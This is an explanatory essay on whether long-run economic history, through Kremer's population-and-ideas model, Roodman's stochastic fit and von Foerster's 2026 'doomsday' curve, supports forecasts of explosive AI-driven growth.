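# Do historical growth patterns support forecasts of rapid AI-driven economic growth?

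## What is the argument from economic history?

Economic growth is the rise in the value of what people produce. For most of history it was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. World output grew by about 0.1 percent a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, according to *Eureka all day long* (2025), an article in The Economist. The rate rose to 0.5 percent between 1700 and 1820, reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century, and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth.

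Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, or 30, or more. They argue partly from history that growth sped up for millennia because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas about how to produce things. This feedback stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that do human work would restore it, they argue, because a growing economy could build ever more of them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, presents this case most fully.

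### Output and what produces it

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product (GWP) for the whole world. GWP equals world population multiplied by average income, so it can double because the population doubles or because average income does.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. A bakery that baked 1,000 loaves a day last year and bakes 1,030 this year has grown by 3 percent. The doubling time is the number of years output would take to double at that rate. For low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, which gives about 23 years at 3 percent and 70 years at 1 percent.

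Economists explain output by its inputs. Labour is the work people do, such as the bakers' hours in a bakery. Capital is the equipment and buildings they use, such as the ovens and the shop. If the same bakers make more bread with the same ovens, perhaps because someone has found a better order for the day's tasks, total factor productivity (TFP) has risen. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technology and efficiency. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman borrows an example of technological progress from the economist Paul Romer. People could once make pictures with iron oxide only by using it as a pigment, but a century later manufacturers were coating plastic tape with it to make video cassettes.

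Economists call a good nonrival if any number of people can use it without using it up. A recipe is nonrival because every bakery in the world can use it at once, whereas an oven can serve only one bakery at a time. Roodman quotes Thomas Jefferson, who compared an idea to a candle flame that can light a second candle without growing dimmer. Much of the historical argument depends on this property, because one more inventor may raise the output of every baker, while one more baker adds only one baker's bread.

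### Steady growth and accelerating growth

In economics, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, however low, so the doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger.

Two hypothetical economies start at size 1 and both double in their first 100 years. One keeps doubling every 100 years, while in the other each doubling takes half as long as the one before (100 years, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on).

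| Size of the economy | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year reached, exponential growth | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Year reached, superexponential growth | 100 | 150 | 175 | 187.5 | 193.8 | 196.9 |

The exponential economy grows by about 0.7 percent a year throughout. The other economy starts at that rate but grows by 2.8 percent a year during its third doubling and about 25 percent during its sixth. No matter how many times it doubles, the total time never exceeds 200 years. It completes ten doublings, reaching 1,024 times its original size, in 199.8 years, while the exponential economy takes a thousand years. The arithmetic gives an economy of infinite size at year 200, a date called a finite-time singularity. No real economy can be infinite, so the pattern has to fail before then, though possibly only after a great deal of growth.

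Roodman uses a numerical example to show how ordinary investment can produce acceleration. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Because each input has tripled, output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

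The result depends on every input being accumulable, meaning that people can get more of it by investing output. In Robert Solow's growth model, a standard model since the 1950s, only some inputs are accumulable. Labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model, and the economy settles into steady exponential growth.

Davidson begins by noting that real history contains both patterns. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Over 10,000 years, however, growth in world output has accelerated. Its rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Extending the first pattern implies annual growth of about 2 percent for the rest of this century, while extending the second implies 30 percent within a few decades.

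### How fast is rapid?

Davidson calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At that pace, output would double every two to three years. His shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the pace with familiar changes. For example, Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

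Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because small differences compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate required. Doubling output in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and increasing it tenfold requires 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
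|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

"Rapid" growth therefore covers very different futures. After 15 years, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would be about twelve times as large as one growing at 10 percent. Even 4 or 5 percent would be extraordinary for a rich country. Moll and Imas point out that growth would have to climb from today's 2 percent instead of jumping overnight, so reaching any of these sizes within 15 years would require even higher rates in the later years.

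### What forecasters expect

The highest figures come from people in or close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to count on "economic doublings" in the 2030s, a remark Elon Musk endorsed. Moll and Imas, who gathered these statements, interpret Douglas's remark as growth of 100 percent a year. Their own baseline for the next 10 to 15 years is 4 to 5 percent, because they doubt that firms will automate the whole economy so quickly. Most economists' estimates are lower still. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects estimates of how many percentage points AI will add to annual growth: 0.07 from Daron Acemoglu, 0.15 from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, 0.25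 to 0.6 for the United States from the OECD, and about 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of five groups, even the median employee of an AI company expected American growth of only 2.5 percent.

Technologists and economists are not cleanly divided. Cunningham also lists a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which growth reaches 18 percent a year, and one from the research group Epoch AI in which it reaches 30 percent by 2035, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect that himself. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much work machines will take over. Acemoglu assumes AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assume machines will be able to do all tasks within twenty. This assumption also drives the three scenarios to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek,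 Jones and colleagues, 2026), which was produced at Anthropic. If AI does 4 percent of tasks, it adds less than half a percentage point to growth. If it does nearly a third of the economy's work (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026), growth reaches 15 percent a year (Fortune, *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, 2026).

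### The argument in five premises

1. Growth sped up over the long run.
2. It did so because output fed population and population fed ideas.
3. It stopped speeding up because human labour no longer grows with output.
4. AI could do human work, and investment can multiply AI.
5. Nothing else would then hold growth down.

If all five claims hold, growth will speed up again once such AI exists. Three of the claims concern the past and two concern the future, so a perfect account of history would not be enough to confirm the forecast, and a flawed one would not refute it. Davidson also has a separate argument that does not need ancient data. Standard models of growth since 1900 often produce explosive growth when they are changed to assume that machines can replace workers. How far history should move a forecast depends on what it adds to this argument.

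It seems safe to say that economic growth is faster now than in the distant past. Ten thousand years ago, world output took around 3,000 years to double, and today it takes 20 to 30 years. But Davidson concedes that the early data are so poor that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. It is therefore unclear whether growth has followed one accelerating curve or jumped from one rate to another. If it jumped only once, around the industrial revolution, there is less reason to expect AI to cause another jump.

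The second premise needs an explanation of why a larger population would make growth faster. It describes a Malthusian economy, in which extra output leads to a larger population and average income stays near subsistence. Davidson imagines that every 100 new ideas let the population double. A small population takes 3,000 years to have 100 new ideas, a larger one takes 1,000, and a still larger one takes 300, so the population doubles faster as it grows.

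Around 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. More output now made people richer instead of increasing their number. Yet populations kept growing, while economic growth in the richest countries held steady rather than speeding up. Explaining this requires adding an assumption to the third premise, that new ideas get harder to find.

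Davidson supports the fourth premise with a thought experiment about laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the right people, would raise world output. After ten billion, another billion would do little, because nobody would be left to use them. AI systems that could do any work a person does on a laptop would remove that limit. Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* makes the same point without AI by imagining a machine that copies adults instantly, whereas raising children takes years of their parents' time. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* identifies labour as probably the only major input that people cannot readily scale up with the economy. To fill that gap, AI would have to do research and run businesses as well as routine work. This leaves open whether machines that do human work would restart the acceleration and, if so, why past automation has not sped up growth.

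The last premise, that nothing else will hold growth down, is the hardest to check because it rules out obstacles that nobody has met yet. Davidson counts slow experiments and the extraction of raw materials among the strongest objections to explosive growth. Epoch AI gives more weight to regulation, to automation that takes a century or more, and to the difficulty of making AI systems do what their users intend. Tasks that only people can do could also limit growth.

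## Why would a larger population make growth faster?

The second premise of the argument describes a loop in which better techniques fed more people, and more people found better techniques. The first half comes from Malthus. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind Roodman's essay, traces the second half to Simon Kuznets, who pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses and that everyone can use what they discover. In 1965, Ester Boserup offered a different reason, arguing that people are forced to adopt new farming methods when their numbers grow too large for the old ones to feed them.

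*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models the feedback loop between population and technology and compares the model with a million years of population estimates. Kremer sides with Kuznets, and against the idea that hardship drives invention, because incomes and technological change rose together for most of history. If hardship drove invention, people should have invented less as they grew richer.

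Kuznets's reason holds only because ideas are nonrival, which Paul Romer built into growth theory in 1990. A better plough takes the same work to invent whether a thousand farmers or a million copy it.

### Kremer's model

In slightly simpler notation than Kremer's, output (Y) depends on technology (A), people (P) and land (T):

Y = A × P^(1−s) × T^s

The caret means "to the power of", and s measures how much land matters to production. Kremer's generous guess for s is one third, since landlords in sharecropping usually take less than half of the harvest. The amount of land is fixed, so he sets T to 1, which makes income per person A / P^s. With s at one third, putting eight times as many people on the same land halves income per person.

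The next step comes from Malthus. Above a subsistence income, m, the population grows, and below it the population shrinks. Kremer assumes at first that this happens instantly, so that income always equals m. Solving for P gives:

P = (A / m)^(1/s)

Technology therefore determines the size of the population. When s is one third, doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people, each as poor as before. The population grows 1/s times as fast as technology, or three times as fast in this case.

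Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that an invention raises technology by a certain percentage. Technology's growth rate is therefore proportional to the number of people, with k standing for the inventiveness of each:

growth rate of A = k × P

Putting the last two equations together gives the result:

growth rate of P = (k / s) × P

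Suppose that a million people produce one invention every 500 years, and that each invention lets the same land and labour yield 1 percent more. Five million people, Kremer's figure for the world in 5000 BCE, would then produce one invention a century. The population would grow by 3 percent a century and, at that rate, double in about 2,300 years. Fifty million people would produce ten inventions a century. The population would then grow by about 35 percent a century and, at that rate, double in about 230 years.

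This is much faster than exponential growth. If inventions arrived at a steady rate regardless of population, the human population would grow exponentially. Animals with unlimited food also multiply exponentially, but when food is limited, their growth slows as their numbers rise.

### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's third equation is optimistic about research. A given number of people always raises technology by the same percentage, however much their ancestors have already discovered. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, which Kremer adopts later in the paper:

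increase in A per year = k × P^λ × A^φ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how the rate of finding ideas depends on the number of people looking at the same time. It equals 1 if twice as many people find twice as many ideas. Duplicated work would push it below 1, while the richer exchange of ideas in a crowded city, which Kuznets stressed, would push it above 1.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect on the growth rate:

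growth rate of A = k × P^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ = 1, the denominator disappears, and if λ is also 1, the equation reduces to Kremer's original. If φ is below 1, each further 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research than the last.

Whether growth still accelerates depends on a race between the top and the bottom of that fraction. As technology improves, research gets harder, but the improvement also feeds more researchers. In a Malthusian economy technology rises in proportion to P^s, so P^s can replace A in the denominator. Since population growth is a fixed multiple of technology growth, this gives:

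growth rate of P is proportional to P^B, where B = λ − s × (1 − φ)

The economy's growth rate is proportional to its size raised to the power B, the scale exponent. B applies to both output and population, because output is proportional to population while income per person stays at subsistence. Growth accelerates if B is above 0, that is, if λ is greater than s × (1 − φ). Growth is exponential if B is 0 and slows down if B is below 0.

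The table sets s at one third and λ at 1, and follows what happens when technology doubles and the population rises eightfold.

| φ | Research needed for a further 1 percent | Number of people | Growth rate | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | 8 times | 8 times | 1 |
| 0 | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 2/3 |
| −1 | 4 times | 8 times | 2 times | 1/3 |
| −2 | 8 times | 8 times | unchanged | 0 |
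| −3 | 16 times | 8 times | half | −1/3 |

A population of 5 million that grows by 0.05 percent a year doubles in about 1,400 years. If φ = −1, then by the time the population reaches 40 million, raising technology by another 1 percent takes four times as much research. But eight times as many people are looking for ideas, so the population grows twice as fast, by 0.1 percent a year, and doubles in 700 years. At 320 million it grows by 0.2 percent a year and doubles in 350 years.

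With φ = −3, the same starting point leads to stagnation. When the population reaches 40 million, improving technology by another 1 percent takes sixteen times as much research as it did at the start, but there are only eight times as many people. Growth therefore falls to 0.025 percent a year. At 320 million people it is about 0.013 percent, and a doubling takes some 5,600 years.

In the accelerating case, each person contributes only a quarter as much to the growth rate after technology has doubled. Growth still speeds up despite this steep fall in returns to research. Past acceleration is therefore consistent with the finding in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) that the productivity of modern research is declining sharply. Whether growth accelerates depends on how steep the decline is compared with how many extra people each improvement could feed.

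Growth could in principle have accelerated through knowledge alone, with each discovery making the next one easier, without any effect from population. Kremer tests this possibility too. With λ at 0, φ would have to be about 4 for growth rates to rise in proportion to population, roughly as he finds they did. Doubling technology would then multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology has roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate, and Kremer concludes that φ cannot be above 1. He thinks it implausible that φ was higher in the past and has since fallen, because systematic science has replaced much of the old tinkering.

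### A test on isolated regions

World population and technology have both risen for so long that their shared trend is weak evidence of which caused which. Kremer therefore compared regions that had been separated since the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BCE, the ice caps melted and the sea flooded the land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania.

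Kremer assumes that the regions began with similar technology and populations proportional to their land area. The larger regions would then have had more people and should have advanced faster. He compares them around 1500, just after Columbus's voyage had restored contact.

The larger the region, the more advanced its technology was. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. Next came mainland Australia, whose people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians, on an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked several mainland technologies, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and ways of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

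Kremer also used his simplest equations to predict each region's population density, after choosing the research productivity that made the prediction match the Old World's actual density.

| Region | Land (thousand km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38,430 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
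| Mainland Australia | 7,690 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | none | 0 | not calculated |

The model fits Australia and Tasmania well, implying hardly any growth there in 11,500 years, but its population density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. Kremer lists possible reasons for the gap, such as differences in land quality and his decision to count sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite very limited contact across the Sahara. He also acknowledges that the simple research equation may be the cause.

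Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have fallen into this order by chance only once in 24 times. Adding Flinders Island makes it once in 120. These odds treat every possible order as equally likely, but a large landmass might come out ahead for other reasons. For example, it probably has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating. Five regions are far too few to separate the effect of population from the other effects of having more land.

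Davidson counts the result as evidence for the population-and-ideas mechanism, which seems fair. But the order of the regions doesn't show whether growth accelerates, because a region with more people at the start would pull ahead for any λ above 0, even if φ were so low that growth slowed down everywhere. The test supports the claim that more people find more ideas, but it doesn't establish the size of B.

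### Objections to the mechanism

Populous countries have often been poor and not especially inventive, which is an obvious difficulty for the idea that more people make growth faster. Kremer replies that techniques spread across borders, even if slowly, and that countries differ in how well they use them. Belgium, for example, is rich because its people and institutions can apply technology invented elsewhere. Research productivity may also rise with income, which would hold back a poor, populous country. In Kremer's model, this effect does not change the long-run trend, because better technology leads to population growth, which keeps income per person constant.

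The industrial revolution is harder to explain by population size. Garfinkel (2020) disputes both Kremer's data and his model in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and points out that Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions. China had roughly thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians usually credit it with negligible technological progress in the same period. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, argues that such differences are noise, because a lead of a few centuries is an ordinary fluctuation over ten thousand years. That defence is reasonable for a theory of the whole world over millennia, but it leaves unexplained where growth took off, and exactly when.

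Garfinkel also thinks the model attributes too much early growth to innovation. In his reading of China's economic history between 200 and 1800 CE, much of the growth came from new crops, first an early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later plants from the Americas. Farmers also drained marshes for rice paddies and terraced hillsides, while markets expanded. Better machines and farming practices seem to have mattered less.

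Roodman answers that economists use "technology" to mean anything, including institutions and culture, that lets a society get more from the same inputs. More people may mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the ones that work. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way inventions do.

Under the broad definition, part of the model still holds. A new variety of rice is as nonrival as a new tool, and knowing how to terrace a hill is an idea. But potatoes and maize reached Asia because ships had crossed the Atlantic, an event that does not become more frequent as a population grows. Land clearing fits even less well, because the model holds the amount of land fixed. To the extent that early growth came from such sources, population growth could have occurred, and even sped up, without the loop causing it.

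Garfinkel also criticizes the model's parameter values. He found that the model may no longer produce acceleration if a key parameter, probably φ, is estimated from more recent data. Kremer had inferred a φ of 0.4 and a λ of 1.2, partly by assuming that modern technology grows by 2 percent a year while population grows by 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues instead estimated research effort from US research spending between 1930 and 2015. Roodman converts their result into a φ of −2.1.

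With λ at 1 and s at one third, a φ of −2.1 puts B at −0.03, so growth no longer accelerates. But this result is sensitive to s. Kremer's figure of one third was generous, and came from a model without tools, buildings or livestock. When he adds capital, he uses a land share of one tenth as an illustration, which raises B to 0.69. With φ at −2.1, growth accelerates as long as s is below about 0.32. Roodman recalculates φ for his own model, in which research uses up output instead of researchers' time, and gets −3.0, which would lower the limit to 0.25.

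So the newer estimate makes acceleration less certain but doesn't rule it out, and much depends on how tightly land constrained ancient farmers. It is also doubtful that a number from twentieth-century American research applies to the period when people were domesticating wheat, since discoveries may have become harder to find at a quite different rate then.

A thought experiment by Garfinkel, which he admits is a little unfair, exposes a deeper problem. In it, the hunter-gatherers of 10,000 BCE live on a much larger Earth and are as numerous as people are today. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as more are discovered, the equations imply that these foragers would advance faster than the modern world does, because just as many people would be looking for ideas that were easier to find. Few people would expect that of a society without writing, schools or laboratories.

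Letting k, the inventiveness of each person, change over time solves this problem. Kremer holds k constant because he expects its ups and downs to average out over very long periods, but he finds it plausible that it rose around the industrial revolution. If k can rise for reasons other than population, then population is no longer the only thing that can speed up growth. The loop may explain part of the acceleration and changes in institutions or science the rest, but we cannot tell from the model alone how much each contributed.

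### Why births later fell

In the model's simplest form, population grows faster and faster without limit. Kremer fixes this by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. People can have only so many children, which limits how fast the population can grow. While technology improves slowly, population growth keeps pace and income stays close to subsistence. As progress speeds up, population growth begins to lag behind it, and income per person slowly rises.

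Higher income at first makes the population grow faster, because fewer people die. Beyond a certain level it has the opposite effect, because higher wages mean parents give up more pay for time spent on children, and education keeps children dependent for longer. Eventually technology improves faster than any population could grow, so incomes climb quickly and birth rates fall. In this account, rising incomes end the feedback loop between population and technology, without famine or a shortage of ideas. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and Roodman notes that it had halved by 2020.

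Unified growth theory is an attempt to explain the Malthusian era, the industrial revolution and the fall in births with one set of equations. Oded Galor and David Weil put parents' decisions at its centre. In their 2000 model, a larger population speeds up technological change, which makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. According to Roodman, Charles Jones went furthest in fitting a theory of this kind to history. Jones's 2001 model explains both technology and fertility rather than taking them as given, and he calibrated it to population and income from 25,000 BCE onward, with a φ of about 0.5.

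These theories make Davidson more confident that the loop drove past growth and that the fall in births ended it. He adds that they are fairly complex and that their designers built them to reproduce these patterns. Economists in 2000 already knew that births had fallen, so reproducing the fall is weaker evidence for a model than predicting it would have been.

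## Does the long record follow one accelerating curve?

Kremer's model ties the growth rate of the population to its size. If that relationship held throughout history, a single curve should fit estimates of world population, or of world output, from the first farmers to the present. Researchers found such a curve decades before Kremer offered his explanation.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. The curve reached infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They published it in *Science* as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The choice of day was probably a joke, and it was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

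Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts why the three scientists thought human populations grow differently from those of other animals. Fruit flies in a jar compete for food, so their population growth slows as they multiply. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming limits on its growth.

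Their formula is approximately 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so the predicted population roughly doubles each time the remaining years halve. The table compares the formula with the population figures Roodman uses.

| Year | Years left | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 127 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 67 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
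| 1980 | 47 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 27 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 17 | 10.9 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 8 | 23 billion | 7.6 billion |

For three decades the forecast was, if anything, too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in Science titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and the population fell below the forecast around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

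When the date arrived last month, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by slightly less than 1 percent a year. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The curve had fitted two thousand years of data, but it stopped fitting within a generation because families began to have fewer children.

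### Why the curve reaches infinity

Von Foerster's curve follows from the equation that Kremer later derived from his model:

growth rate of Y = c × Y^B

Y is the size of the population or the economy, c is a constant, and B is the scale exponent. In von Foerster's fit, B is about 1, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

When B is 0, growth is exponential and doesn't depend on whether people interact. Two isolated tribes that each grow by 1 percent a year also grow by 1 percent when counted together. With B above 0, the tribes would grow faster as one society than as two. Roodman points out that this kind of growth therefore requires some interaction between people, such as the copying of inventions.

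The time left until infinity follows from the doubling times. Whenever Y doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 1/2^B as long. If r stands for that fraction and the last doubling took D years, all the remaining doublings together take:

D × (r + r² + r³ + …) = D × r / (1 − r)

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If B is 0.55, as Roodman estimates, each doubling takes 0.68 times as long as the one before. The next four would end in 2032, 2041, 2047 and 2051. The infinitely many doublings after 2019 would take 41 years in total, so output would reach infinity around 2060. Growth would pass 30 percent a year around 2053. The forecast of explosive growth therefore needs the equation to hold for decades, but not until output reaches infinity.

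Calculus gives a shortcut. Under this equation, 1/Y^B shrinks by the same amount, B × c, every year. When it reaches zero, Y is infinite. Dividing 1/Y^B by B × c gives:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The predicted date depends heavily on the starting growth rate. The 2060 date assumes that growth had followed an accelerating curve and reached about 4.4 percent a year by 2019, but in Roodman's data, output grew by about 3 percent that year. Starting from 3 percent with the same B, the shortcut gives 61 years, so output would become infinite around 2080.

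### Measuring the acceleration

Kremer estimated B from his own series of population figures. For each pair of successive estimates, he compared the average growth rate between them with the population at the start. Using data up to 1960, he found a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, and another version of the regression gave 1.03. Both are close to 1, the value in his simplest model.

Output seems to accelerate less sharply. *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output and puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. But different periods imply very different dates for infinite output, whereas a single curve would imply the same date throughout. Growth from 1 to 500 CE implies a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 implies about 2100, and growth from 1300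 to 1950 implies the late twentieth century.

Roodman's 2020 study is the most thorough attempt to fit a single curve. He starts in 10,000 BCE because older figures are even more speculative, and because innovations may have spread quite differently before people had language. He estimates world output at each date by multiplying population by average income. His population figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of world population up to 1400, and mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison after that. Maddison also supplies incomes for the years 1 and 1000, and from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year in 1990 prices, which gives a world output of $1.6 billion for a population of four million.

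| Year | People | Income per person | World output | Average growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | $400 | $1.6 billion | |
| 5000 BCE | 5 million | $404 | $2.0 billion | 0.005% |
| 1 CE | 168 million | $467 | $78 billion | 0.07% |
| 1000 | 265 million | $453 | $120 billion | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 million | $625 | $274 billion | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1.04 billion | $712 | $741 billion | 0.3% |
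| 1913 | 1.79 billion | $1,543 | $2.8 trillion | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 3.04 billion | $2,764 | $8.4 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2000 | 6.08 billion | $6,057 | $36.8 trillion | 3.8% |
| 2019 | 7.62 billion | $9,663 | $73.6 trillion | 3.7% |

Up to 1500, the long record is mostly a record of population. The number of people rose about 110-fold, while income per person rose by roughly half. Where Roodman has no income figure for a date before 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption can fail over short periods. Historians think the Black Death left surviving Europeans better off, but in Roodman's series world income falls slightly between 1300 and 1400. Garfinkel doubts that the older population figures can show acceleration at all.

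### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's regression treats the combined effect of plagues, wars, lucky inventions and other surprises between two population estimates as a single error at the end of the interval. But a plague early in the interval leaves fewer people to have ideas, which slows growth for the rest of it, while a lucky invention early on leaves more people and speeds growth.

Roodman therefore uses stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that change partly at random. His equation has the same accelerating term as before, plus a small constant rate of decay and a random shock at every instant. Each shock changes the size of the economy, which affects later growth. He tested the method on simulated histories with a known value of B. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for estimates from regressions like Kremer's.

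For actual world output since 10,000 BCE, he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A model with constant exponential growth fits far worse, and his statistical test decisively rejects it. If the ancient figures are roughly right, the growth rate has not been constant over the past 12,000 years.

The estimate also bears on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Roodman's model, a B of 0.55 corresponds to a φ of about 0.2, where φ is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. That is far more favourable than the −3.0 he derives from modern American research. By his formula, a φ of −3.0 corresponds to a B of only about 0.15. An economy growing by 3 percent a year would then reach infinity in about 220 years, compared with 61 years when B is 0.55. The model therefore allows acceleration with either value of φ, but it is much slower with the one from modern research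 data.

Roodman then used the fitted equation to simulate alternative histories, each starting with $1.6 billion of output in 10,000 BCE. In one batch of twenty described in his essay, output exploded by 3000 BCE in one history but still had not exploded by 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is a good fit, but not a very demanding test, because the simulated explosions are thousands of years apart, which makes the range between those percentiles wide.

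He had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output a possibility instead of a near certainty, but it remained nearly certain. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Both figures leave out the main reason to doubt the forecast, which is that the equation may be wrong or may stop holding.

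The median is earlier than 2060, the date in the worked example, because Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate. For an economy as large as the world's in 2019, his estimates imply growth of about 7 percent a year, but actual growth had averaged less than 4 percent since 2000. The forecast therefore starts from a growth rate nearly double the actual one.

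### How firm is the date?

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data. He varied the starting date and used either annual figures after 1950 or one figure per decade.

| Data begin in | Figures after 1950 | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | Annual | 0.52 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Annual | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.55 | 2047 |

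He mildly prefers the last version. Annual figures include booms and recessions, when output temporarily departs from its trend, and he suspects that this lowers the estimate of B. The argument is reasonable, but the choice matters a lot. Switching from decade to annual figures delays the date when the curve reaches infinity by 19 years in the longer series and 26 in the shorter one.

When the data start a million years ago and include annual figures after 1950, the fitted model implies a 98 percent chance that growth would never take off. Growth took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman suggests that our ancestors may have been very lucky, and that people could only be here to study the question if they had been. He also says the model is surely incomplete, which seems the simpler explanation. The same equation probably can't describe both early humans without language and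 the modern economy.

Errors in the ancient figures matter less than one might expect. Roodman takes his error margins from a database built for climate research, which puts them at 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for 1 CE, 25 percent for 1700 and 1 percent for 2000. When he lowered every figure in proportion to its margin and refitted the model, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043.

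However, this check moves all the figures in the same direction, by amounts that shrink steadily towards the present, so it changes the overall steepness of the record but largely preserves its shape. If the true population was higher than the estimate in 3000 BCE but lower in 1 CE, the acceleration between those dates would be weaker, and Roodman's test would not reveal it.

Roodman's comparison of his own series with DeLong's is more telling. He ends both in 2000 to make them comparable. DeLong's figures then give a median date of 2022, which has already passed, and Roodman's give 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data, up to 2019, makes Roodman's median date sixteen years later, 2047.

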